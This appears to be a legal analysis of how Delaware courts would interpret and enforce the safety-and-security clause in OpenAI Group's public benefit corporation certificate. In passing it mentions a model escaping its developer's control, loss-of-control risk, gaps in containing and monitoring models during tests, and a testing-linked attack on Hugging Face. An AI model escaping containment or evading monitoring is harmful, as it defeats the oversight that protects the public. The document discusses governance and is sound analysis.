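Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give California's Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes. According to Not For Private Gain, paragraph 17 of the Delaware statement contains a similar requirement. The California notice requirement covers fewer changes than the Foundation's right to consent does.

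| Change | Foundation's written consent | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| The mission in the certificate | Required | 21 days |
| The safety and security clause alone | Required | Not clearly required |
| The Foundation's sole right to appoint directors | Required | 21 days |
| The Group's corporate governance guidelines | Required | Not required |
| The Safety and Security Committee's authority | The Foundation's own decision | Advance notice of material changes, with no fixed period |

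The notice requirement in paragraph 19 applies to "any change to the PBC mission as set out in the PBC Delaware charter". An edit to the safety and security clause would change only how directors must treat the mission, not the sentence that states it. The requirement is more naturally read as not covering such an edit, because the drafters wrote "any provision of Article III" when they meant the whole article, and they didn't use those words in paragraph 19. The Attorney General could still argue that changing any part of Article III changes the mission as set out there, because paragraph 7 describes it as the article "which states the Mission of the PBC".

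The Attorney General would have a better argument under paragraph 8, in which OpenAI represents that the certificate contains the clause. OpenAI could reply that a representation only has to be true when made. But paragraph 8 has no time limit like the one in paragraph 3, which limits the promise about the nonprofit's mission to the time of the restructuring. The memorandum also remains in force until both sides agree in writing to end it. A court could therefore conclude that OpenAI must keep the clause in the certificate, even if it doesn't have to warn California before changing it.

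When notice is due, the 21 days do not start until the Attorney General has all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. He has no veto, but he has time to object or go to court. Without notice, he might learn of an amendment from Delaware's public records after it had taken effect. He might learn of it sooner at his regular meetings with OpenAI's executives if someone raised the subject. The simplest solution would be for California and OpenAI to add the clause to the list in paragraph 19.

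### A listing and a new certificate

Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the certificate as of September 2026, but the Group would probably amend it if it listed on a stock market. Companies usually adopt a new certificate when they go public, because their preferred stock converts into common stock and many of the investors' special rights end. According to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the Group's original certificate authorizes about 17.9 billion shares of common stock and 5.5 billion shares of preferred stock in several series, a structure that a new certificate could simplify.

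Before OpenAI can market the shares, it will have to publish a registration statement, normally with the certificate it plans to use as a public company. The Foundation's consent rights would apply if that certificate changed Article III. Not For Private Gain has asked the Foundation to publish any approvals it gives. If the new certificate required directors to consider the mission "primarily" instead of "solely", they could take stockholders' losses into account again.

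## What "safety" and "security" cover

The Group's directors could weaken the clause without amending the certificate by taking a narrow view of what counts as a safety or security issue. The certificate does not appear to define "safety" or "security". The lawyers at Not For Private Gain, who cite the certificate by article and paragraph, complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not explained the words. They probably would not have done so if the public certificate defined them.

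They suggested that OpenAI could clarify the committee's powers by disclosing the relevant language in its contract with the Foundation. That would help, but a definition in the contract would govern only the contract, and a court could give the same words a different meaning in the certificate.

OpenAI has since used the words without defining their limits. On 30 November 2026 it published an essay, credited to Altman and Brockman, saying that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI evidently applies the phrase to work on models before their release, which matters because some of the laws and policies that a court might consult deal mainly with released models.

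### How Delaware courts read a certificate

Delaware judges interpret a certificate of incorporation as a contract. They give its words the meaning a reasonable outsider would, regardless of what the drafters privately intended.

When a contract leaves a word undefined, judges often consult a dictionary. Lorillard Tobacco v. American Legacy Foundation (2006) concerned a settlement between tobacco companies and state attorneys general. The settlement funded a foundation that ran anti-smoking advertisements, but barred it from any "personal attack" on, or "vilification" of, a company. Lorillard claimed that the advertisements broke this rule. The settlement defined neither term, so the Delaware Supreme Court compared the advertisements with dictionary definitions and ruled for the foundation.

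Judges also read the document as a whole. In Osborn v. Kemp (2010), the same court said it would give effect to every term and reject a reading that produced an absurd result. In Rhone-Poulenc v. American Motorists (1992), it held that words are not ambiguous merely because the parties disagree about them.

Airgas v. Air Products (2010) is the leading example of a Delaware court using outside evidence to interpret an ambiguous certificate. Air Products was trying to buy Airgas against its board's wishes. Airgas elected only a third of its directors each year, so a buyer needed two annual meetings to win a majority. In September 2010 the stockholders adopted a bylaw proposed by Air Products that moved the next annual meeting up to January. The certificate provided that directors' terms ended at the annual meeting "in the third year" after their election, which could mean after three full years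 or at any annual meeting in the third calendar year. The Supreme Court found the wording ambiguous and looked at how other companies and model forms used it. The wording was overwhelmingly used to mean three-year terms, so the court struck down the bylaw.

Judges also give weight to how the parties behaved before their dispute, as the Court of Chancery explained in Sun-Times Media Group v. Black (2008). For example, if the Group's board routinely sent decisions about teenagers to the Safety and Security Committee, that practice would be evidence of what the clause covers.

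When outside evidence does not settle the meaning, judges can use several tie-breaking rules. In Kaiser Aluminum v. Matheson (1996), preferred stockholders challenged a plan to reorganise the company's common shares, and the court could not tell from the certificate whether they were protected. It read the wording against the company, which had drafted it, and in favour of investors' reasonable expectations, an approach it called a last resort. Under Centaur Partners v. National Intergroup (1990), a provision that lets a minority of stockholders block the majority must be clear and unambiguous. Under Frantz Manufacturing v. EAC Industries (1985), judges prefer a reading that makes a bylaw lawful to one that makes it void, and they could apply the same preference to a certificate.

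These tie-breakers mostly favour investors who want the clause to cover less. The Group's stockholders did not write the clause, it removes a protection the statute gives them, and it is easier to defend as a form of balancing if it covers a small part of the business. But the tie-breakers apply only if the text and the outside evidence leave real doubt. Buyers of stock in a company whose stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity might also reasonably expect its directors to take a wide view of safety.

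### The grammar of the clause

The California Attorney General described the clause as covering safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", including whatever the Safety and Security Committee's members do or decide in that role and whatever the Group's board does or decides "with respect to such matters". If the certificate follows this wording, most of the dispute concerns three phrases.

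"Related to" is a loose phrase. In a 1995 case about employee benefits, the United States Supreme Court observed that "relate to" would have no limit if judges read it as broadly as possible. In the clause, the phrase connects the *issues* to the *enterprise*. It widens the range of people and events that can give rise to a covered issue, such as a customer who misuses a model, a thief who steals one, or a subsidiary that tests one carelessly. It does not turn a question about subscription prices into a safety issue.

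"The OpenAI enterprise" is also a broad term. Read literally, the clause could cover a blocked fire exit in the company's San Francisco offices. Paragraph 10 of the memorandum uses a narrower phrase, "safety and security of AI and of" AGI, for the information that the committee's chair receives. A court could infer from the difference that the clause covers more than AI. It could also conclude that no reasonable investor would expect the board to consult humanity's interests about fire exits, and use paragraph 10 to interpret what the drafters meant.

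"Including" normally introduces examples. In Federal Land Bank v. Bismarck Lumber (1941), the United States Supreme Court considered whether a federal bank had to pay state sales tax on lumber. The statute exempted the banks from taxation, "including" taxes on their capital and income, and the court held that these examples did not limit the exemption. Delaware judges need not follow that decision when they read a certificate, but it reflects ordinary usage. Not For Private Gain wrote in 2025 that the attorneys general "define" safety and security issues to include the committee's actions. The definition does cover those actions, but it is not limited to them.

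Section 102(d) of Delaware's corporation law lets a provision in a certificate of incorporation depend on facts outside the certificate, including "a determination or action by any person or body", if the certificate clearly explains how those facts affect the provision. The committee can therefore bring a matter within the clause by acting on it, as long as it stays within its powers.

OpenAI could argue that the committee's remit limits the clause, because the board's "such matters" are only the matters that the committee handles. The memorandum describes that remit as reviewing safety and security processes and practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The argument is weak, because the phrase about model development and deployment appears in paragraph 9, which deals with the committee, and not in paragraph 8, which describes the clause. Paragraph 9 also introduces the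 phrase with "including", so it may not give the committee's full remit. The Delaware Department of Justice called the committee "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues", which suggests that others make such decisions too. On its website, OpenAI describes the committee's role as governance over the safety and security practices "of all of OpenAI", without mentioning models.

### Three readings

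The narrow reading covers only catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. It fits the reason for the clause, because the mission concerns AGI, where the stakes for humanity are highest. It also leaves most of the business subject to the balancing duty. But the ordinary meanings of "safety" and "security" aren't limited to large-scale harm. The committee can also halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit, and the clause expressly covers the committee's decisions. A reading limited to those thresholds would exclude decisions that the attorneys general took care to include.

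The middle reading covers whatever falls within the committee's remit, which is the safety and security of models as OpenAI develops and deploys them. That includes ordinary safety defects as well as catastrophic ones, provided they concern a model. The wording best supports this reading, which also gives directors a workable test.

The weakness of the middle reading is that OpenAI's own boards control the remit. The Foundation's board set the remit in an unpublished consent, so if the clause covered nothing beyond it, the Foundation could narrow the clause without amending the certificate. A judge would also hesitate to define a term in a public certificate by a document that investors have never seen. The middle reading therefore works better as a minimum than as a complete definition.

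The broad reading covers any harm to people from OpenAI's activities, along with information security and possibly national security. It is closest to the dictionary definition of "safety", which is freedom from danger or injury, and the officials' statements when they made the deal give it considerable support. According to Claims Journal (2026), Bonta predicted that "safety will be prioritized" and called protecting children the "top priority". Jennings's office described a "public safety mission". A judge who found the clause ambiguous might consider these statements, although the officials were describing their own success to the public, and investors may not have read them.

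Harm to teenagers is the hardest case. OpenAI could argue that the clause doesn't cover it, because otherwise the memorandum would not need its separate promise about teenagers in paragraph 12. But paragraph 12 obliges OpenAI to take measures, whereas paragraph 8 limits the reasons on which directors may act, so the promise would not be redundant even if the clause covered teenagers. Paragraph 12 also describes the risks to teenagers as arising from "development and deployment", almost the same words as the committee's remit. On that evidence, harm that a model does to a teenager falls within the middle reading too.

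The broad reading becomes unmanageable if it includes every public use of the words. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In that sense, making ChatGPT cheaper or releasing a powerful model quickly would be a safety decision. If nearly everything were a safety issue, the three-way balance that the company's statute requires would almost disappear.

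A court would most likely adopt the middle reading as a minimum and decide case by case how far the terms extend beyond the committee's remit. Their plain meaning is too wide for the narrow reading, but the statute and the clause's opening reference to an "appropriate balance" count against the widest version of the broad reading.

### How laws and companies use the same words

If a court found the phrase ambiguous, it would probably ask what people in the AI industry meant by it in October 2025, much as the Airgas court asked what other companies meant by an annual meeting. The answer would depend on which industry documents the court consulted.

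In the OpenAI Charter, "long-term safety" means making AGI safe. The Charter also gives "safety and security concerns" as a reason to publish less research. The concern is presumably that other people could misuse what OpenAI published, which fits the narrow and middle readings better than a reading that includes, say, a chatbot's effect on a lonely user.

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, supports the narrow reading. The April 2025 version covers capabilities that could cause "severe harm", which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed its Astra model at the framework's top level because, with the right tools and access,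 the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI filed the announcement under both "Safety" and "Security" on its website.

OpenAI did not mean the Framework to cover everything it calls safety. When it dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in 2025, it said it would handle those risks through other policies. OpenAI uses the Framework to decide which dangers need special controls, and a risk can be a safety issue without needing them.

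California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025, four weeks before Bonta's office concluded the memorandum. It requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only listed types of incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

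The Act does not define "safety and security". An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to write a "safety and security protocol" to guard against mass casualties and comparable disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, two weeks after OpenAI's nonprofit board adopted the consent that set the committee's remit. People who followed AI policy at the time would have associated the phrase with very large risks.

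The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, has a chapter entitled "Safety and Security". It applies only to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Developers must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

They must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. In the code, safety measures deal with what a model does, and security measures protect the model from theft or unauthorised access. This is probably the best evidence of what AI specialists mean by the two terms, and it suggests that "security" in the clause refers to protecting models and systems, not to national defence.

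These documents are weaker evidence for the narrow reading than they appear. They impose burdens on companies, so they set thresholds to spare small developers and minor risks. They had to state those thresholds because the word "safety" alone does not imply them. The clause has no threshold, though its drafters could easily have borrowed one.

The thresholds also differ. In the invented example of a model that helps users attack hospital networks, one major attack would cost the public $20 billion. That is far less than the hundreds of billions that count as severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. It is more than the amount in SB 53, but the attack might not be a listed incident because people would be directing it. If either standard defined what the clause covers, the Group's directors could weigh the stockholders' $450 million against the safety of the hospitals.

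OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European code, is no better a guide. According to Not For Private Gain, it mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally. A clause limited to external release would not cover the kind of testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

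OpenAI and California have used the words more broadly when they were not defining a legal duty. OpenAI (2026) put "youth safety" next to the safety of frontier models under the heading "Safety" in its June 2026 policy agenda, but listed deepfakes and the effects of AI on work under "AI resilience". In October 2026, when at least eight states were suing over harm to children and other users, OpenAI answered that it had built "safety protections" for children into ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These statements would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue in a Delaware court that protecting children is not a safety issue.

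California's usage is closer to the middle reading. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which Bonta filed against the Foundation and the Group in November 2026, alleges "alarming gaps in OpenAI's safety and security infrastructure", specifically in containing and monitoring models during tests. But Bonta was describing a cyberattack and had no reason to list everything the phrase covers. The complaint was also written a year after the certificate, so it is weak evidence of what investors understood when the Group adopted it.

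### Six decisions

The readings lead to different answers for many decisions OpenAI's leaders might face. In the table, "covered" means directors may consider only the mission, and "not covered" means the balancing duty applies.

| Decision | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a test before a release | Covered if the test concerns a catastrophic risk | Covered | Covered |
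| How much computing power safety researchers get | Covered if the research concerns catastrophic risk | Probably covered | Covered |
| Age checks to protect minors | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Not covered | Not covered unless it changes how the model behaves | Covered only where the advertising could harm people |
| A contract with a defence ministry | Covered only if it creates a catastrophic risk | Covered as to the model's safeguards and how OpenAI deploys it | Covered as to any harm, and perhaps national security |
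| Lobbying on an AI law | Not covered | Probably not covered | Arguably covered if the law concerns safety |

Skipping a test is the easiest case, because deciding whether a model is ready for release is central to the committee's work. But the narrow reading would exclude a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, since such mistakes usually harm people one at a time.

Computing power is harder to classify because allocating it is also a budget decision. The Group cannot use safety researchers' chips to serve customers or train its next product. Few people would call a company's whole computing budget a safety issue, but the board cannot set the researchers' share without affecting everyone else's. The sensible solution is to apply the clause to how much computing power the safety work needs, and the balancing duty to how the Group divides the rest. Directors would then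 have to decide what the research was worth to the mission before they looked at what the same chips could earn. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical audit that marked the first anniversary of the restructuring, also treats staffing as a safety matter and counts the closure of four safety teams against the company.

Age checks cost money, annoy adult users and turn some customers away. If the clause does not cover age checks, the board can weigh these drawbacks against the protection of teenagers, although OpenAI's promise in paragraph 12 still stands. If the clause does cover them, the board cannot consider stockholders' losses, but it can still consider adults' inconvenience and loss of privacy, because adults are part of humanity.

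Whether to sell advertising at all is a commercial decision on any sensible reading. A narrower question, such as whether to let gambling companies advertise to people who have told ChatGPT about their debts, is a safety issue on the broad reading. Advertising would also become a safety issue on the middle reading if OpenAI trained the model to steer conversations towards an advertiser's products, because that would change how it developed the model.

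A defence contract raises the question of whose security the clause protects. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee reviewed its contract with the Pentagon. The middle reading would cover the uses that the contract allowed and any safeguards that OpenAI removed for the military. If "security" included national security, the board would have to consider only the mission when deciding whether to sign. This would not necessarily favour the contract, because the mission refers to all of humanity. Directors could count American military strength only to the extent that they thought it benefited humanity, including the people it might be used against.

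### Lobbying

Not For Private Gain objects that the clause "does not explicitly extend" to lobbying. This objection is serious because lobbying can affect more models than any one release. Suppose a bill would require every developer to let outside experts test its models. If the Group's board opposed the bill because of the cost of compliance, it would be considering a financial loss that it must ignore when deciding about its own tests. If its opposition succeeded, OpenAI's competitors would be free of the requirement too.

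The word "explicitly" leaves some room for argument. A bill about testing OpenAI's models concerns safety and is related to the OpenAI enterprise, so a supporter of the broad reading can argue that the clause already covers a board vote on it. OpenAI's own policy agenda would support this argument, because it discusses under the heading "Safety" what governments should require of frontier models. The argument would not cover lobbying about copyright, taxes or electricity, where safety is not the subject.

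On the other side, the committee reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and taking a position on legislation is neither development nor deployment. Companies also seldom put such positions to a board vote, so there might be no board decision to challenge. The attorneys general could have named lobbying in the clause, and a judge would probably not add it for them. The objection is therefore a good criticism of the deal, even though an advocate could try to contest it in court.

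Even if the clause did cover lobbying, it would not stop OpenAI's executives or shareholders from spending their own money on politics, because it regulates the board's decisions. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), the group was spending millions of dollars to influence at least 48 races for Congress while OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules. OpenAI said the donation was personal.

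### Who decides what counts

The clause applies only after someone has recognised an issue as one of safety or security. If the board labels a matter "commercial", the balancing duty applies instead, and the statute's safe harbour protects almost any informed and disinterested decision. In the hospital example, the clause favoured waiting eight weeks, but the directors could release the model at once by calling the delay a question of product scheduling, because the balancing duty allowed either choice.

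The board does not have the final say on what "safety" and "security" mean. Interpreting a certificate is a question of law, so a court would not defer to the directors' definition unless the certificate gave them the power to define the terms. But directors will classify matters far more often than courts review their classifications, and stockholders cannot challenge a classification they don't know about.

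Employees often classify an issue before any director sees it. If a product manager treats a missing test as a scheduling problem, it will not reach the board, and the directors cannot decide it by considering only the mission. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's employees made many safety and security decisions in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, including whether to supervise the models and when to resume testing. The clause puts the duty on the board, so directors would need to tell employees which issues to bring to them.

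The Safety and Security Committee is the main check on mislabeling what counts as a safety issue. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast about the restructuring, the host Rob Wiblin suggested that if the committee's members had "full discretion to define what safety and security is", there would be almost no limit to the constraints they could put on releases. They may not have that discretion, because the committee gets its authority from the unpublished consent and contract, which may define its subject. The committee also cannot turn an issue into a safety issue by voting on something outside its role, since the clause covers its members' decisions only "in their capacities as such". Still, if the committee chose to review age checks as a deployment practice, the Group's directors would find it hard to resist, because the attorneys general had identified the committee as a central decision-maker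 on safety.

The chair is well placed to notice a mislabeled issue because he attends the Group's board meetings and receives the directors' papers. He would need to read the commercial papers as carefully as those marked "safety", and the papers would not help him if management had kept the issue from the board.

A director who ignored the clause because she wrongly decided that an issue did not concern safety or security could not rely on the certificate's protection. The statute's safe harbour might not help her either, since it protects decisions that involve balancing, and the certificate did not allow her to balance on that issue. In a doubtful case, a director's safest course is to ask what the mission requires and to record why an informed board could also have reached the same decision by balancing.

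Conversely, a board that wanted to refuse a takeover offer, or to delay a product for reasons of its own, could call the matter a safety issue to avoid considering the stockholders' loss. This danger most concerns Fried and Reiter. A broad definition makes such a claim easier to defend, so investors have as much reason as safety advocates to want OpenAI to define the terms.

The Group could adopt a written list of the decisions it treats as safety and security issues, with a rule that doubtful ones go to the committee. If the list were public, outsiders could compare it with what the board does. A stock market listing may force the Group to address what the clause covers, because it would have to describe the clause to new investors and warn them about its effect on their returns. That description could influence a later court. Under the approach in Kaiser Aluminum, a judge who could not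 otherwise decide what the phrase meant would ask what investors reasonably expected, and the description would have shaped those expectations.

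## How a court would review a decision made under the clause

Suppose the Group's board approves the release of a model, and someone claims that the directors considered the share price when they were allowed to consider only the mission. Only a stockholder could bring that claim in the Court of Chancery. If the court treated the case as a suit to enforce the balancing duty, the stockholder would need at least 2% of the shares, as the Foundation and Microsoft have. California's Attorney General could also sue, but in San Francisco and to enforce the memorandum.

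### Breach of the certificate and breach of duty

Delaware courts first ask whether the statute, the certificate and the bylaws allowed a board's action, and then whether the directors acted consistently with their fiduciary duties. A stockholder could challenge the release at either step.

If a plaintiff claimed that the board had violated the certificate of incorporation, the judge would independently decide what the clause required and compare that with what the board did. The business judgment rule would not protect the directors, because a board has no discretion to exceed its powers. In Sanders v. Wang (1999), the directors of the software company Computer Associates awarded three executives more than 20 million shares under a plan that authorised 6 million. They argued that they had adjusted the number for stock splits. The Court of Chancery found the limit unambiguous and ruled against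 them before trial. That limit was in a plan approved by stockholders, not in the certificate, but the same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a certificate.

A breach of OpenAI's clause is harder to identify than a breach of a charter term that can be checked by counting shares, because the clause restricts what directors consider. Two boards could approve the same release on the same evidence, and only one of them might violate the certificate. A plaintiff would need to prove what the directors had considered, but not that the release was unwise or that the directors were selfish.

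A board that considered both the mission and the share price when it decided to release a model has not "solely" considered the mission, even if the mission alone would have justified the release. In that case a court might only declare that the board had violated the certificate, since a second vote would produce the same result. If the share price had changed the decision, the natural remedy would be an order to decide again on the mission alone, perhaps with the model withdrawn in the meantime. Delaware courts often treat acts that violate a certificate as void, but they developed that doctrine for acts such as issuing shares, and it is hard to see how a court could void the release of a model that millions of people had already used.

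In a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, the court examines the directors' conduct, including whether they were informed, loyal and acting in good faith. The plaintiff would want the court to apply enhanced scrutiny, the stricter review that Delaware uses for sales of control. Under an earlier decision quoted in Cook, enhanced scrutiny applies when the circumstances can subtly undermine the judgment of even independent directors and the directors are also intruding on stockholders' rights, such as voting. Commercial pressure can undermine directors' judgment about a release, but the release decision does not intrude on stockholders' rights. A court would therefore probably apply the business judgment rule and its test of gross negligence, which Cook describes as close to recklessness.

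### Whether the safe harbour applies

The safe harbour in section 365(b) of the Delaware Code protects informed and disinterested directors only for "a decision implicating the balance requirement". OpenAI's clause takes safety and security issues out of the usual balance.

A plaintiff could argue that directors who are forbidden to balance interests cannot claim the statute's protection for balancing decisions. OpenAI could reply that the balancing duty covers all of a PBC's business, that a decision can "implicate" a requirement without applying it, and that the clause begins by mentioning an "appropriate balance". This reply is consistent with OpenAI's best defence of the clause's validity, which is that the clause is a way of balancing. OpenAI would probably win this argument, though the statute's drafters are unlikely to have considered a clause like this one.

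Whether directors can use section 365(b) makes little difference if they are careful. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe section 365(b) as in effect a statutory business judgment rule. Directors who could not use it would rely on the ordinary business judgment rule, which gives them nearly the same protection.

A more important limit is that the safe harbour covers a director's fiduciary duties but does not excuse a breach of the certificate. A board with no conflict of interest could study a release thoroughly and still lose on the claim that it breached the certificate if it took the stockholders' gain into account.

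The clause may also change what it means for a decision to be "informed". In the MPower case, Cook expected a complaint that a decision was uninformed to cover all three interests that the directors had to balance. Under the clause, directors consider only the mission, so a complaint that they never studied the danger to the public would cover everything they needed to know. If OpenAI insisted that "informed" still referred to all three interests, its directors would have to study the stockholders' finances to qualify for the safe harbour, even though the clause would require them to ignore that information when deciding.

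### Bad faith and exculpation

Bad faith is one of the few things for which directors can be made to pay damages. The Delaware Supreme Court gave its best-known account of the term in 2006, when it upheld a ruling in favour of Disney's directors over a severance package of about $130 million for the company's former president. One of its examples was a director who intentionally fails to act when she knows she has a duty to.

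Ryan v. Gifford (2007) is closer to OpenAI's situation. Stockholders of the chipmaker Maxim had approved a plan under which executives' options could not have an exercise price below the share price on the grant date. A stockholder alleged that the directors had backdated options to days when the price was low, and had told investors that they were following the plan. Chancellor William Chandler refused to dismiss the case, holding that directors who intentionally violate such a plan and make false disclosures about it act disloyally and in bad faith. A director of the Group who knew that the clause applied, considered the share price anyway, and then approved minutes denying it would be in a similar position.

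Most directors who broke the clause would probably have a better excuse. Exculpation under section 102(b)(7) would also protect many of them from damages if the Group's certificate provides for it.

| What the director did | Breach of the certificate | Breach of duty | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered revenue because she honestly thought the mission needed it | Probably not | No | No |
| Considered the share price after honestly deciding that the issue did not concern safety or security | Yes, if the court disagrees with her | Carelessness at most | No |
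| Considered the share price without asking whether the clause applied | Yes | Carelessness, or bad faith if she avoided the question on purpose | Only for bad faith |
| Knew that the clause applied and considered the share price anyway | Yes | Bad faith | Possible |

A director in the last row might invoke section 365(c), under which a disinterested director's failure to balance is normally not bad faith. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the section would not help her, because she did balance, weighing the stockholders' interests when the certificate prohibited it. She could answer that the clause is itself a form of balancing, so breaking it is a failure to balance. That theory, which is the best defense of the clause, would then also protect people who deliberately broke it. A judge would probably avoid that result by treating a knowing violation of the certificate as a separate wrong.

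Even when damages are possible, a stockholder may have trouble showing a loss. If the board releases a model early to please investors and nothing goes wrong, the company has made money, and its stockholders have nothing to recover. The company loses money only if the model causes harm that leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. An injunction or a declaration would usually be more useful to a stockholder who cares about the mission, and exculpation does not prevent either. But she would have to learn about the decision before the release, or soon after it.

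### Directors' shares and outside businesses

Both the safe harbour and the business judgment rule require directors to be disinterested. A director is ordinarily interested if she stands to gain something important to her that other stockholders will not share. The Delaware Supreme Court recently applied this test to a company's plan to move its legal home from Delaware to Nevada, where directors are harder to sue. The trial court thought the move might specially benefit the directors and the controlling stockholder by reducing their future liability (Morris James, 2026). The Supreme Court reversed because, on the facts alleged, they had received no material benefit that was theirs alone.

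Under this test, a director who owns shares in the Group is not interested just because an early release would raise their price, since every other stockholder would gain in proportion. Section 365(c) applies a similar rule to balancing decisions. The rule makes sense in an ordinary company because a director's shares give her the same goal as the stockholders she serves. But the Group's directors are not supposed to pursue that goal on safety and security issues, so their shares give them a reason to break the clause. A court might still follow the usual rule, because otherwise almost any director with a substantial shareholding would be disqualified from voting on safety. The case for an exception would be strong if a director had most of her wealth in the Group's shares and the vote came just before a stock market listing.

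Outside business ties are easier to analyse because other stockholders don't share the benefit. Suppose a director runs a company whose next product depends on an unreleased OpenAI model. As a customer, she would gain from an early release, and if the gain was large enough, a court would probably treat her as interested. The usual solution is for her to recuse herself. The two MPower directors appointed by one of the lenders did not vote on the lenders' offer. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to check at the outset whether they have enough disinterested directors to make a decision or need a committee of them.

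A board does not usually lose its protection because one director is interested. If most directors who voted were interested, they would normally have to prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company, which means showing a fair process and a fair price. This test works for a sale or a loan, but a model release has no price in that sense, so a court would have to focus on the process.

In paragraph 15 of the memorandum, OpenAI promised the California Attorney General that most of the Group's directors would be independent, but it left the Group's board to decide who qualifies. A Delaware judge would not have to accept the board's decision. The decision could carry more weight if the Group lists its shares, at least for transactions in which some directors have a stake. Under section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, as amended in 2025, courts presume that a listed company's director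 is disinterested if she is not a party to the transaction and the board has found her independent under the stock exchange's rules. A plaintiff needs substantial and specific facts to overcome the presumption.

### Proving what the directors considered

A plaintiff usually has to write a convincing complaint before she can question directors or read their emails. Her main way to get evidence for it is section 220 of the corporation law, which lets stockholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing.

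Delaware narrowed section 220 in March 2025. A stockholder must now describe her purpose and the records she wants in reasonable detail, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. She can normally get board and committee minutes, the papers directors received for their decisions, and a few other formal documents, such as directors' independence questionnaires. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce a substitute. To get anything else, such as emails, she must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

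These rules give a company a strong reason to keep formal minutes, because complete minutes usually keep directors' emails private. The rules also matter more for OpenAI's clause than for most disputes, since a director would be most likely to admit in an email that she was thinking about the share price. If the complaint survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff gets much wider access to evidence, including emails and the directors' sworn testimony.

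A stockholder in the Group also has no right under section 220 to inspect the Foundation's records, because the Foundation is a separate organisation. She might therefore see the Group board's records about a release but not the Safety and Security Committee's.

Like Akerman, Cooley advises PBC boards in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) to record at the time how they weighed all three interests. It expects minutes to be the central exhibit in future cases.

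This is good advice for most boards but dangerous for the Group's. On a safety issue, minutes showing that the directors carefully weighed the stockholders' financial interests would be evidence that they broke the certificate. The Group's lawyers therefore need to decide before the meeting whether the clause applies, and prepare different papers and minutes if it does.

### Two sets of minutes for one release

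Return to the invented model that sometimes helps users attack hospital networks. The board decides to release it on the planned date instead of waiting eight weeks for better safeguards. Its minutes might read:

> The chief financial officer reported that an eight-week delay would move $600 million of revenue out of the quarter. Directors discussed how investors would react. The head of safety reported that the new safeguards were unfinished. The board approved release on the planned date.

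Or they might read:

> The head of safety reported that the new safeguards were unfinished and described interim monitoring. Directors discussed the model's value to hospitals' own security staff and the likelihood that competitors would soon release similar models. The board considered solely the Mission and determined that releasing the model on the planned date would best serve it.

The first set of minutes would give a plaintiff most of her case. OpenAI could argue that the directors saw the revenue as a means to the mission, but the minutes contain no sign of that reasoning, and the discussion of investors' reactions suggests the opposite. With the second set, a stockholder would have trouble getting past a motion to dismiss, because the record contains relevant reasons, a discussion of the risk and the right legal conclusion.

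A well-advised board could produce the second set of minutes whatever its real reasons were. The chief financial officer could present the revenue forecast at a finance meeting the day before. Management could then ask staff for a paper explaining how the planned date serves the mission. A lawyer could remind the board of the clause at the start of the safety discussion and draft the final sentence of the minutes afterwards. Nobody would have to lie, because people who want a release to go ahead can easily come to believe the good reasons for it.

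The plaintiff would have to look for inconsistencies. The finance papers might show that management had promised the date to investors before anyone assessed the risk. The estimated chance of an attack might have fallen from 3% to 1.5% between two drafts without new evidence. The mission paper might contain no argument for waiting. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee could also be an important witness, because he sees what the Group's directors see but has no vote to defend.

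Judges are also suspicious of minutes that a board writes late. In a 2007 case about the sale of Netsmart, a software company, the judge, Leo Strine, criticised the directors for approving the minutes of many meetings in bulk after stockholders had sued. Not For Private Gain wants the Safety and Security Committee to keep "contemporaneous" records. A standard sentence at the end of the minutes could show that the committee had considered the mission "solely", but not that it had done so "effectively", which Not For Private Gain also wants.

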